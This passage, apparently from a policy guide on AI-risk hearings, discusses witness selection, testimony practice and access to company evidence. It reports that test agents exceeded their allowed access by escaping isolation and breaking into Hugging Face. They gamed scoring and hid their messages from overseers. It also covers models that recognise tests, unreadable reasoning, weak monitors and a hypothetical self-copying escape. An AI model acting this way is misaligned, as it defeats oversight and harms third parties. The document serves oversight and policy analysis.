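Leach's most useful finding for a committee is that senators repeated witnesses' claims without the qualifications. At the first hearing, Altman said he hoped AI would one day help with climate change and curing cancer, but added: "Our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things." At the second, Blumenthal gave curing cancer as an example of AI's "enormously productive uses" without that warning. Leach's other example is weaker, because Senator Dick Durbin kept the uncertainty by saying that drug companies "could" use AI to find new treatments. Leach gives quotations but no count, so the paper doesn't show how often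 senators dropped the qualifications. A committee can easily guard against this by inviting someone who will explain how far a promised benefit is from working, and members can also ask the optimistic witnesses about this directly.

The evidence that senators got their beliefs from industry is weaker. Leach quotes William Dally of the chip maker NVIDIA saying that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker using the same image. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker cannot have picked it up from Dally's testimony. Leach also uses testimony from Dally and another executive to show industry making the argument about Chinese AI, but Senator Chris Coons had already raised his worries about it at the first hearing.

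Independent witnesses also made large claims about AI's benefits. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor whom Leach codes as purely academic, told the second hearing that AI matching human abilities would be worth at least $14 quadrillion. Russell had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, so he was hardly promoting the industry. Leach says belief in the benefits was widespread among the witnesses. That makes it harder to trace the senators' optimism to the companies, since the senators could have heard the same claims from Russell or read them in a newspaper.

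Leach could reply that companies fund much academic research and so shape professors' assumptions. That may be true, but six hearings can't show it. A better test would compare what the same senators said at hearings with and without developers on the panel, or compare their opening statements with what they said after the testimony. Two of the six hearings, on journalism and election deepfakes, had no witness from a leading developer and dealt with harms already under way, so they could supply part of the material for such a test.

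### Witness lists from 2026

Recent hearings have had rather different panels. The lists below come from the Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026), the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026), the House Science Committee's *Innovation at Work* (2026) and the House Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But When*. The list for the 4 June hearing comes from Hendrix (2026), *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. The 10 December hearing has not yet taken place, so its list could change.

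| Hearing | Companies and industry bodies | Universities | Think tanks, evaluators and other organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June, House, AI and cybersecurity | Google; Frontier Model Forum; Corridor Security | None | Electronic Frontier Foundation |
| 11 June, Senate, AI and the economy | Information Technology Industry Council | None | Hudson Institute; American Enterprise Institute; AI Now |
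| 30 September, Senate, rogue AI agents | Dragos | Georgetown | METR; Apollo Research; AI Futures Project |
| 1 December, House, benefits of AI | Generate:Biomedicines; Rhodium Scientific | UCLA | A11yVets |
| 10 December, House, readiness for a major incident | Dragos; Armadin; Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition | None | AI Now |

Seven of the 17 witnesses (41%) at the first four hearings came from companies or industry bodies. Even if those witnesses were a random sample from all the year's AI hearings, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 65%. The hearings are a handful with accessible witness lists, on five different subjects, and not a random sample, so they can't show whether industry's share of witnesses at AI hearings has grown or shrunk since 2023.

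None of the 21 people on the five lists is a federal official, although officials made up a quarter of witnesses in the long-run data. This is not strong evidence that AI committees avoid officials, because a committee may hear officials together on another day, and a sample of five hearings can easily miss that day. If each place independently had a one in four chance of going to an official, a list of 21 without one would occur only about once in 400 times, but committees don't fill places independently. The lists do support Warren's narrower complaint that no administration official was due to appear on 11 June.

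A few cases are more informative than the totals. The panel of 30 September shows that a committee can fill a technical hearing without calling a developer. The Senate Banking Committee's hearing shows that a chair's theme need not determine every witness. The committee's *Chairman Scott Leads AI Hearing* (2026) describes the hearing as being about how AI can strengthen the economy and keep the country ahead of China. Yet one witness, Sarah Myers West of AI Now, testified about the risks that the AI industry poses to the economy, according to the AI Now Institute (2026). She may have been the Democrats' choice, though the committee's notice doesn't show who proposed each witness.

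An organisation's name can also obscure its ties to industry. The chair introduced the Frontier Model Forum, which sounds like a research body, as an industry-supported nonprofit. Its director, Chris Meserole, named its six member firms as Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, though he said he was not there to advocate particular policies. Google therefore had its own witness at that hearing and belonged to the organisation that another witness represented. Evaluators have interests as well. On 30 September, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models, recommended independent testing of them. Apollo's interest doesn't make the advice wrong, but a committee should also hear it from someone else.

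### Checking a witness list

A balanced list need not give each side the same number of places. If logs show that about 700 agents took part in a break-in, a committee doesn't need a witness to deny it. It does need more than one view on how likely people are to lose control of AI, because specialists disagree about that. Staff can check a draft list against these points:

- Each witness is there to answer a question that the committee has written down. If nobody can say which question a famous guest will answer, the place should go to someone else.
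- At least one witness has seen the main evidence at first hand, as an investigator or as an engineer at the company.
- Someone on the panel will dispute each contested claim. One way to find that person is to ask the other witnesses which critic they take most seriously.
- If there is a bill, the panel includes someone who would have to comply with it and someone it is supposed to protect.
- Staff have looked up who funds each organisation and who its members are.
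- At least one name came from outside the staff's usual contacts, for instance from a call for evidence or from the Government Accountability Office. Otherwise the same few people will keep appearing.

Several signs suggest that a chair chose witnesses to support a settled position. The strongest is that the chair has already announced a bill and every witness favours it. Another is a single critic among several supporters, especially if the critic's expertise is in a different subject. It is also a bad sign if people who helped write a bill appear as outside judges of it, or if the hearing's title gives the answer. The title of the 1 December hearing, "How Artificial Intelligence Is Improving American Lives", comes close to that. A hearing on benefits can still be fair if the same committee holds another on risks, so it helps to look at a year of the committee's hearings before judging one.

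When invited witnesses decline, a fair list can look biased. Someone unaware of Altman's refusal might think that Hawley had excluded the developers from the 30 September hearing. Committees could resolve most such doubts by publishing, with each witness list, who declined and which party proposed each witness.

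## Preparing and giving testimony

After a committee chooses its witnesses, its staff contact them informally. The chair then sends each one a letter with the time, place and subject of the hearing, a copy of the rules, and the deadline and format for a written statement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). The first contact is a good time to ask what the committee wants to know, who else will be on the panel and whether a member is working on a bill. Senator Josh Hawley announced his liability bill only the day before his hearing of 30 September 2026, so a witness who hadn't asked about a bill could have prepared for the wrong discussion.

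### From the disclosure form to the corrected transcript

The House of Representatives requires witnesses from outside government to file a disclosure form. They must list any federal grants and contracts, and any payments from foreign governments, that relate to the subject of the hearing and that they or their organisation received in the past three years. They must also say whether they are a director, officer or adviser of an organisation with an interest in that subject. The Senate has no such rule that covers all its committees.

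The form does not require disclosure of a lot of relevant information. For example, Hanna Brandt, the invented adviser, would have to disclose her post in the licensing campaign, but not that her laboratory receives funding from a foundation that owns shares in a developer.

Witnesses should therefore disclose more than the rules require. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, urged the Senate to require better monitoring of AI agents. Apollo sells Watcher, a product that monitors AI agents (Apollo Research, *Apollo Update May 2026*, 2026). Apollo is open about this, and Hobbhahn may well be right about monitoring. But a senator shouldn't need to read a company's blog to learn about a witness's commercial interest, which the witness can mention in the first paragraph of the written statement.

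Senate witnesses must generally submit a written statement at least one day before they testify (Palmer, 2007). The Homeland Security Committee, whose subcommittee held the September hearing, asks for it 48 hours ahead. The statement has room for definitions, sources and doubts that won't fit into a speech.

In the Senate, the chair decides whether to swear in witnesses. Hawley swore them in on 30 September. At a House hearing on AI and cybersecurity in June, the chair administered the oath under a committee rule, according to the transcript in Hendrix. Lying to a congressional investigation is a crime with or without an oath, so an unsworn witness should be as careful as a sworn one.

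A witness's opening statement normally lasts five minutes. Members then take turns asking questions. In the House, some chairs call on members by seniority and others by order of arrival, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings*. Each member has only a few minutes, so a long answer may leave no time for another question. Witnesses who don't know an answer can offer to send it later.

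After the hearing, members often send more questions in writing. The replies may appear in the printed record, as Heitshusen (2026) notes, and are the witness's best chance to supply a missing source or restore a qualification. Witnesses can also check the transcript. The Homeland Security Committee lets them ask to correct grammar and transcription errors, but not to change what they said. A witness who got a fact wrong should write to the chair at once and ask for the letter to be added to the record.

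House of Commons select committees can swear witnesses in under an Act of 1871 but rarely do. The Public Accounts Committee did so in 2011, when it questioned the tax authority's senior lawyer about a settlement with Goldman Sachs. Misleading a committee is a contempt of the House even without an oath, although the House has little practical power to punish it. Most witnesses make no opening speech, and the clerks usually tell them the likely topics in advance. Afterwards they can correct errors in the transcript, and they send anything more substantial as a further written submission. Parliamentary privilege prevents anyone from suing witnesses over their evidence, which could matter a good deal to a former employee who has signed a developer's confidentiality agreement.

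### Who testified on 30 September

Five people testified at the "Rogue AI" hearing: Chris Painter of the evaluator METR, Hobbhahn, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm, Kurt Gaudette of the industrial cybersecurity firm Dragos, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Hawley said he had also invited Sam Altman of OpenAI, who declined. An OpenAI spokesperson told Roll Call that the invitation had arrived the Friday before. Written statements were due 48 hours before the Wednesday afternoon hearing, so Altman would have had little more than a weekend to write one, which is a reasonable excuse for missing one hearing. The company was still talking to Congress in private, and the spokesperson mentioned dozens of meetings with members of both parties in recent weeks.

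Painter's job was to describe the Hugging Face break-in. He began *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) by stressing that policymakers need "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed". Gaudette also kept to what he knew. He said that AI was not necessarily inventing new ways to attack industrial systems, but was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry". Liu reports that his example was an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, where an AI system directed the attacker to the network that runs the equipment and tried thousands of password combinations. Gaudette included a detail that made the example less alarming, which was that the attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.

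### Kokotajlo's opening statement

Kokotajlo had a harder task because he was talking mainly about the future. He fitted more than 900 words into his five minutes. The table separates the main types of claim in his speech.

| What Kokotajlo said | Type of claim | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| At the leading companies, AI writes almost all the code | Reported fact | Company records could confirm it; he named no source |
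| About a thousand agents attacked Hugging Face | Reported fact | METR's investigation, which counted about 700 in the break-in itself |
| OpenAI let METR investigate only one incident, with six days on its premises | Reported fact | METR can confirm it |
| OpenAI and Anthropic spend around half their computing power on AI research and development | Estimate | "Recent estimates", which he did not name |
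| About a 50% chance that companies automate AI research by the end of 2028 | Forecast | His own judgement |
| Tests will soon provide almost no evidence of how AI behaves in new situations | Forecast | Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them |
| METR was like an investigator at Jurassic Park who may ask about only one dinosaur escape | Analogy | Nothing separate |
| Make the industry much more transparent | Recommendation | The limits on METR's access |
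| Cut the share of computing power that goes to AI research, for example to 10% | Recommendation | The estimate, the forecasts and a view of how much risk is acceptable |

The facts about METR are the best supported, because the investigators' president was on the same panel. Kokotajlo also quoted Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, twice. In the first quotation, Selsam admits that he barely looks at raw code any more, which is first-hand evidence, but only about one person's habits. In the second, he predicts that models will increasingly seem to share their makers' aims when they do not. Selsam's job gives this prediction some weight, but it is still an opinion.

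Kokotajlo openly called his 50% a guess. Hobbhahn also said that fully automated AI researchers could arrive within two years, but "could" fits a probability of 10% as well as one of 90%. Hobbhahn's *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude made a piece of training code run three times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026. It also reports that Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic's own AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Progress this fast makes full automation by 2028 plausible, but it doesn't show whether the chance is closer to 25% or 75%, because the remaining work may be the hardest to automate.

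The evidence doesn't fully support the forecast about testing. If models behave better when they recognise a test, the results become less useful, as Hobbhahn also warned. But "almost no evidence" is a much stronger claim, and evaluators can make tests more realistic or monitor models in use.

The analogies help listeners follow the argument, but they are not evidence. The Jurassic Park analogy helps convey vividly that METR saw only one of several incidents, but it also encourages senators to assume that the incidents METR couldn't examine were as dangerous as the dinosaur escapes in the film. METR couldn't check whether they were, which is a good argument for more access.

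A committee could turn the first recommendation into law fairly easily. LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, reports that Kokotajlo wanted companies to give third parties their incident logs and information on how they divide their computing power. The second recommendation is much harder to draft. Cutting the share from half to 10% would mean moving four-fifths of that computing power to other uses, and a regulator would have to decide whether an experiment counted as ordinary AI research or as safety research, which Kokotajlo wanted to encourage, when many experiments are both. He suggested checking whether companies were slowing down by looking for a visible decline in their progress towards automating research. Congress would need the information in his first recommendation to do that, so it makes sense to pass the transparency rules first.

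### Ohm on the law and Hobbhahn under questioning

Ohm's best-known line was also an analogy. He told senators to replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in a report on the Hugging Face incident, and said the result would read like an indictment with "the defendant's own confession of guilt".

This analogy is more useful than the dinosaurs because it isolates the legal problem. Breaking into a computer is a crime when an employee does it on purpose. But nobody at OpenAI told the agents to break in, and under the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, would not seek a charge under current law. Another lawyer, Elimu Kajunju, thinks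 that a company can no longer claim ignorance after several such incidents. Ohm himself told the senators that the need to prove intent could limit criminal cases, so the line about a confession gives too simple a view of his testimony on its own.

Most of Ohm's advice was about civil law, under which a company can be made to pay without having committed a crime. He said that state negligence and product liability law and the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair or deceptive practices might already apply. He also suggested that Congress let consumers sue developers when agents carry out cyberattacks, and impose strict liability for death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, gave some support to the case for a new law, saying in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that courts were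 unlikely, at least in some circumstances, to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law.

Ohm's proposal is narrow enough for Congress to enact. But it might not cover the incident that prompted the hearing, since nobody was hurt at Hugging Face and a platform for sharing AI models may not count as critical infrastructure. The right to sue that he suggested would probably be more useful to victims of a similar attack. A senator could usefully have asked him about that.

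Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hobbhahn how far AI systems were from communicating in ways that people could no longer clearly interpret. Hobbhahn answered "Minus 12 months," explaining that a year earlier, researchers studying one OpenAI model had found reasoning that was partly not in English and that people could not fully understand.

Hobbhahn's answer was direct and he supported it with an observation, but it went a little too far, because one model with partly unreadable reasoning doesn't show that people can no longer follow AI reasoning in general. He was more careful when the discussion turned to how anyone could monitor such systems. He said that researchers had no reliable solution, and that training other models to translate would be "a very brittle solution". This admission was useful to the senators, because if nobody can yet recover readable reasoning once it is gone, Congress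 has a reason to consider his proposal that developers preserve it.

### When senators ask about China

The hearing was about how to stop AI agents from attacking computers and who should pay when they do. Several senators moved on to whether slowing down would be too risky for America. Rick Scott repeatedly said that the Chinese Communist Party "wants to destroy our way of life". Gary Peters worried that limits at home would put the country at a disadvantage if China had none. Joni Ernst and Gallego disagreed about what the Chinese government would do.

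Competition with China is a proper concern for a senator, but none of the five witnesses was there as a specialist on it. Very different proposals were also discussed as if they all meant a pause. Ernst objected that China wouldn't pause if America did. That is relevant to Kokotajlo's proposal on computing power, but much less so to making companies hand over incident logs or pay when their agents damage a power station.

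A witness can refocus the discussion by separating these proposals. Kokotajlo could have said that his first recommendation would take some staff time at companies without changing their training plans, while his second would slow them down. According to LaCasse, he argued that his plan could also slow China's most advanced AI. That may be true if Chinese developers learn a great deal from American ones, but the committee would need to hear from someone who had studied the Chinese developers.

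### Advocates and honest brokers

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. describes four roles for a scientist who deals with policymakers. A pure scientist publishes findings and leaves others to use them. A science arbiter answers factual questions. An issue advocate tries to narrow the choice by arguing for a particular policy. An honest broker of policy options widens the choice, or at least makes it clearer, by setting out the options, including ones the broker dislikes, and the probable consequences of each.

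Pielke thinks all four roles are legitimate. He objects to what he calls stealth advocacy, where scientists say they are only reporting the facts but select facts that promote a policy. He also thinks arbiters are most useful when people agree on the goal and the facts are fairly certain, but neither condition holds for AI risk.

On 30 September, Painter was closest to a science arbiter. Kokotajlo was an open advocate who labelled his recommendations and said that the government should intervene. Ohm acted partly as an honest broker by describing several legal routes, but he favoured one. Nobody fully played that role, which would have meant also explaining the case for leaving the law alone, a lot to ask of one person in five minutes. Pielke thinks a group usually does the job better than an individual, and gives the former Office of Technology Assessment as an example. A committee can get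 some of the same benefit by inviting advocates who disagree.

Scientists have good reasons to recommend laws. Hobbhahn knows that models can recognise tests, so he could warn the senators that a single test before release might miss dangerous behaviour. He could also suggest that independent evaluators work inside companies throughout development. Few senators would have worked that out from the research alone. If scientists recommend nothing, members will also get more of their ideas from companies, and OpenAI was clearly willing to meet them.

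One objection is that a recommendation always includes a judgement about values. Kokotajlo's forecasting work helps him judge how fast AI may improve, but not how much delay in new medicines is worth a given reduction in risk. Scientists may also know little about how a law would work in court. Another worry is that advocacy makes people distrust the science, though some evidence is reassuring. In 2017 John Kotcher and colleagues showed 1,235 Americans statements by a fictional climate scientist. His credibility held up when he called for action on climate change, and fell only when he backed building nuclear power plants. But the participants were members of the public, and a senator who opposes regulation may be less forgiving.

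On balance, scientists who know of a useful law should recommend it. They should say which parts of the recommendation rest on science and which on their own values, and describe at least one alternative that a reasonable person might prefer.

### How members question researchers

Even a well-prepared witness may get few real questions. *Scientists in Congress* (Ban, Park and You, presented in 2026) examines how legislators treat witnesses from universities and think tanks, using records of 760,000 witnesses from 1961 to 2022 and hearing transcripts from 1997 to 2018. It measures grandstanding (broadly, making political statements to an audience instead of seeking information) and analytical engagement (asking about evidence, causes and effects).

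Members of both parties grandstanded more when they questioned researchers, especially when the researchers came from think tanks or the hearing covered a polarised issue. Republicans consistently grandstanded more than Democrats and engaged less analytically, particularly with university researchers. Members with less educated constituents also tended to grandstand more when questioning researchers.

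So far only a conference abstract is public, and it doesn't include the size of these differences, so it is unclear whether they are large enough to change how a witness prepares. It also doesn't include how Ban and colleagues scored the questions, which matters because a hostile question can still be analytical, and some members make a speech and then ask something useful. It is also unclear how much the party difference depends on who invited the witness. If Democrats invited more of the researchers, Republicans would more often have been questioning witnesses the other party chose. The transcripts end in 2018, before Congress held its main hearings on advanced AI.

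Party averages are a poor guide to individual senators. On 30 September, Scott spoke about the Chinese Communist Party's hostility to America, while Ashley Moody, also a Florida Republican, asked the witnesses about transparency, information sharing and incident reporting. Researchers should prepare a short factual answer for both kinds of senator. If a question is really a speech, the witness can answer any part that concerns evidence and leave the rest.

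### Four common failures and how to repair them

Witnesses often give a probability without clearly defining the event. Kokotajlo gave a 50% probability that companies would automate AI research, but senators might disagree about whether that had happened if AI ran every experiment while people still chose the goals. Witnesses can avoid this problem by describing an event that an outsider could check. For example, a witness could give the probability that by the end of 2028 at least one developer will train a leading model with people doing less than a tenth of the research work. The witness should also say whether the number comes from data, a model or personal judgement.

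Another mistake is answering a question outside one's field because a senator asked. When an expert on testing AI predicts what the Chinese government will do, the prediction is a layperson's opinion, but it will appear in the record as expert testimony. It is better to say "I don't study China", answer any part one knows about, and name someone who can answer the rest.

When a striking figure lacks a source, the witness can easily fix this by citing one in the written statement, since footnotes can't be read out in a five-minute speech. Kokotajlo's "around half" of computing power may be right, but his listeners could not tell who had made the estimate or how. For the House hearing in June, Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum submitted a written statement that cites an Anthropic document by page number, as well as tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (Meserole, 2026). A reader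 can see that one source is a company describing its own product and the other is a government body.

Some recommendations fail because no committee could enact them. Hobbhahn wanted AI training to become more like other kinds of engineering, with more predictable results. Congress can't order this, but it could give a named agency money to research how to predict the way training changes a model's behaviour, and ask for a report in two years. A witness should also find out what the committee has power over. The Judiciary Committee usually handles changes to the hacking law, so Ohm's suggestion would probably have to go there. The Homeland Security Committee could itself take up Gaudette's requests for better sharing of information about cyberattacks and a clearer federal contact for utilities under attack.

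Suppose a senator on that committee asks Hanna Brandt how likely an AI system is to escape and what Congress should do. She could make all four mistakes in one answer:

> It's more likely than not. Studies show that most of these systems already try to escape, and China certainly won't stop building them. We need a global agreement before it's too late.

With some preparation she could say this instead (all the figures are invented):

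> I use "escape" to mean that an AI agent copies itself to a computer its developer doesn't control and runs there for at least a day. I'd put the chance of a confirmed case by the end of 2027 at about 30%. That's my judgement, and some colleagues I respect would say less than 10%. In my laboratory's tests, four agents out of 50 tried to copy themselves when we left them a way to do it. We designed those tests to encourage this, so the rate in normal use is probably lower. The study is in footnote six of my statement. I don't study China, so I'd refer you to someone who does. This committee could require companies that sell AI to the government to report any such attempt within 72 hours. I chair a campaign for licensing developers, which is a much bigger step, and you could support the reporting rule without supporting licensing.

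The second answer takes about a minute, perhaps a quarter of the senator's time, and a newspaper would be more likely to quote the first answer. But the staff can look up the study, a critic can dispute the 30%, and someone can draft the reporting rule that afternoon. If the senator wants to know why Brandt's colleagues chose a lower number, Brandt can explain in her written replies.

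## Getting evidence that AI companies hold

OpenAI let METR read the records of the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face, so Chris Painter could tell senators how many there were. Outside experts can test released models themselves, but for an unreleased model or an incident inside a company, they can usually speak only about what the developer lets them see. Committees have six main ways to get evidence that developers hold.

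| Route | What it can supply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that companies publish | A detailed technical account | The company chooses what to include |
| Agreed access for an evaluator | An outsider's reading of internal records | The company sets the terms and can refuse next time |
| Former employees | First-hand knowledge of how a company works | Their knowledge goes out of date, and those who speak may not be typical |
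| Company witnesses under oath | Answers with a legal penalty for lying | The company may send someone who doesn't know |
| Subpoenas | Documents and witnesses that a company has held back | The committee must know what to ask for, and the company can resist |
| Legal duties to report | Notice of an incident before anyone asks | They cover only the events that the law defines, and the public may never see the reports |

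### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack software. The tests used weaker safeguards than its public products, but OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from each other. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They found a way to exchange messages, got online and broke into Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

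OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates of the incident. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to the agents. The staff linked the agents to the break-in the next day, and the company told the public on 21 July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its own models were responsible.

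OpenAI's account includes facts that embarrass the company. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a security problem in early July didn't know about the board. OpenAI also found that its training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. These admissions are probably true, because companies have little reason to invent them. But readers can't tell what OpenAI might have left out.

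A company can also answer later questions easily by pointing to a report it has published. On 10 September Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies information about the risks of its models, and Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation. A company spokesperson responded that OpenAI had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026).

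### What METR could examine

METR's account confirms Kokotajlo's statement to the Senate that METR could investigate only one incident and had six days on OpenAI's premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes three visits of about two days each between 29 July and 16 August. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

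Kokotajlo left out that OpenAI had first planned a single two-day visit. The investigators pointed out gaps in the data after each of the first two visits, and OpenAI invited them back. Their set of transcripts, the records of what each agent did and how it reasoned, grew from about 285 to about 1,300. They revised their report substantially as a result, so a committee should be wary of findings from a two-day visit.

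His Jurassic Park analogy was slightly too strong. The agreed scope excluded other incidents, but several OpenAI researchers told the visitors that the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May.

OpenAI set the investigation's dates, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The table shows how these terms affected Painter, who could pass on only what his colleagues had learned.

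| What a senator might ask | Could METR's investigation answer it? |
|---|---|
| How many agents took part, and what did they do first? | Yes |
| Did the agents know they were going beyond their task? | Yes, from their written reasoning |
| Had OpenAI's models done similar things before? | Only in part, from what staff mentioned |
| How did training produce this behaviour? | No |
| How did agents get into OpenAI's own research cluster by 19 July? | No |
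| Will OpenAI's new safeguards prevent another incident? | No |

OpenAI has published its own answers to the last three questions. Its report came out on 26 August, the same day as the investigators' report. The investigators had not seen it beforehand and did not check its claims. OpenAI accurately described their work as an independent investigation of "model alignment issues", meaning ways the models' behaviour departed from what the company wanted. A hurried reader could still think METR had vouched for all of OpenAI's account.

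The investigators could request data from OpenAI but not search its systems, and they couldn't question the main model involved, which OpenAI had shut down. They also depended on OpenAI for their tools. Many transcripts were far too long for people to read, so agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the analysis. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. In one case an analysis agent failed to make clear that another agent's behaviour was malicious. Wijk and colleagues did not catch the model lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

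METR took no payment, though the investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Their private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI let them publish 30. The investigators sensibly stated at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the text notes it.

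The accounts differ on two numbers. According to Liu, Painter testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, but METR's report gives "tens of thousands" and notes that OpenAI removed some quantities. METR's report also says that an agent found two working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while OpenAI's report says 14. The agent may have found two at first and the rest later. Neither difference changes the main story, but a committee's staff could easily have cleared up both by asking METR and OpenAI before the hearing.

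### The New York City Council hearing

On 5 October all 51 members of the New York City Council could question both former employees and current representatives of AI companies. The hearing lasted ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*, which has the full text. Jacob Coxon came voluntarily, while Kokotajlo and Alex Turner came under subpoena. Gioino calls this rare for the council. A subpoenaed witness may still be willing to testify, and Kokotajlo had testified to the Senate only five days earlier. A subpoena can help a willing witness who has signed a confidentiality agreement, because it legally requires them to speak.

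The former employees were most useful when they described their own work. Coxon said that AI now wrote most of the code at these companies and that "people do not check it that carefully anymore". Turner had tried to stop Google signing a Pentagon contract and had sent 25 pages of proposed contract language and oversight measures to Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis passed the proposals to two policy executives. According to Turner, Google signed the contract before the executives had finished evaluating them.

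The three knew much less about the Hugging Face break-in. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, Turner worked at Google DeepMind, and Coxon had most recently worked at Anthropic. Kokotajlo correctly told the council that OpenAI took days to notice what its agents were doing, but he knew this from published accounts, as any outside expert would, not from his time at OpenAI.

AI companies mostly sent policy staff to the New York City Council's hearing on AI risks. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) lists Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, and policy directors from Google and Meta. Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who runs the team that looks for dangerous abilities in its models, so he was the best person to ask about testing.

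Council speaker Julie Menin asked each company to quantify the worst-case risk. Dwyer said she didn't know and didn't think it mattered whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was acceptable. Menin called this "flippant at best" (Izaguirre, 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*). Dwyer also said that companies should not train a model unless they can make an extremely strong case that people can keep it under control. A council member could have followed up by asking whether OpenAI had made that case in writing for the model behind the July incident, and who had reviewed it. Dwyer could have looked up the answer even if she didn't know it that day.

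SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sent nobody on 5 October despite a subpoena. It appeared on 16 October after the New York City Council threatened further legal action, according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*. Devin Kim, a former employee, alleged that SpaceXAI had fired him for raising safety concerns about its chatbot, Grok. He said that only three of its 200 technical staff had worked on safety training while he was there. The company's witness, a government affairs manager, testified under oath that she was unaware of his dismissal and his allegations.

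A company witness who says she doesn't know the answer may well be telling the truth. An oath discourages lies, but it doesn't make a company send someone who knows the answers. In US civil lawsuits, a party can give a company a list of topics, and the company must then prepare a witness to give the information reasonably available to it. A committee could attach a similar list to its invitation or subpoena, and ask the company to confirm in writing that its witness can cover each topic.

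### How much weight to give insiders

People who resign in protest are not a random sample of a company's staff, because colleagues who are content with its safety work tend to stay, and their employer may not let them speak freely. Companies choose their own representatives, who usually have salaries and shares at stake. Testimony from two opposing panels therefore doesn't fairly represent what employees think. An anonymous survey of technical staff, run by someone outside the company, would represent their views better.

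Former employees can have other motives too, such as owning shares in a developer or working for a campaign. Menin has also proposed a bill that would give whistleblowers part of the fines that AI companies pay for breaking the law. This would compensate people who risk their careers, but it would give them a reason to exaggerate. The risk of exaggeration seems modest, because whistleblowers would receive nothing unless the authorities established a violation.

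Motives matter less when someone else can check the claim. The council could ask SpaceXAI for its staff list to test Kim's figure of three in 200, or ask Google for the messages about Turner's 25 pages. It can't check Turner's estimate of a one in three chance of an AI takeover this way, so it should treat the estimate as one expert's judgement, even though inside knowledge may have informed it.

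### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Current employees have more recent knowledge than former ones, but they also have more to lose. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI and the researchers disagree about why (Chan 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

OpenAI called it a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. It did not give details.

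Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired over how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave no further explanation. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models easy to monitor. According to the three researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

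Outsiders can't tell which account is right without the messages and the policy, which OpenAI holds. Both could be partly true, since a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while trying to make a model safer. It is also unclear whether Korbak's contact with METR concerned the Hugging Face investigation or something else.

The effect on other employees depends only partly on who is right. METR's investigators spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers and found them forthcoming. Researchers interviewed in future will know that a colleague lost his job, by his account, over the way he talked to METR. If they don't know what he did wrong, the safe choice is to say less. The three researchers wrote that they feared this effect, though nobody has measured it. OpenAI could reduce the problem by telling staff in writing what they may discuss with an evaluator and whom to ask when they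 are unsure. Future access agreements should include those rules so that the evaluator knows them too.

### Reporting duties in California and New York

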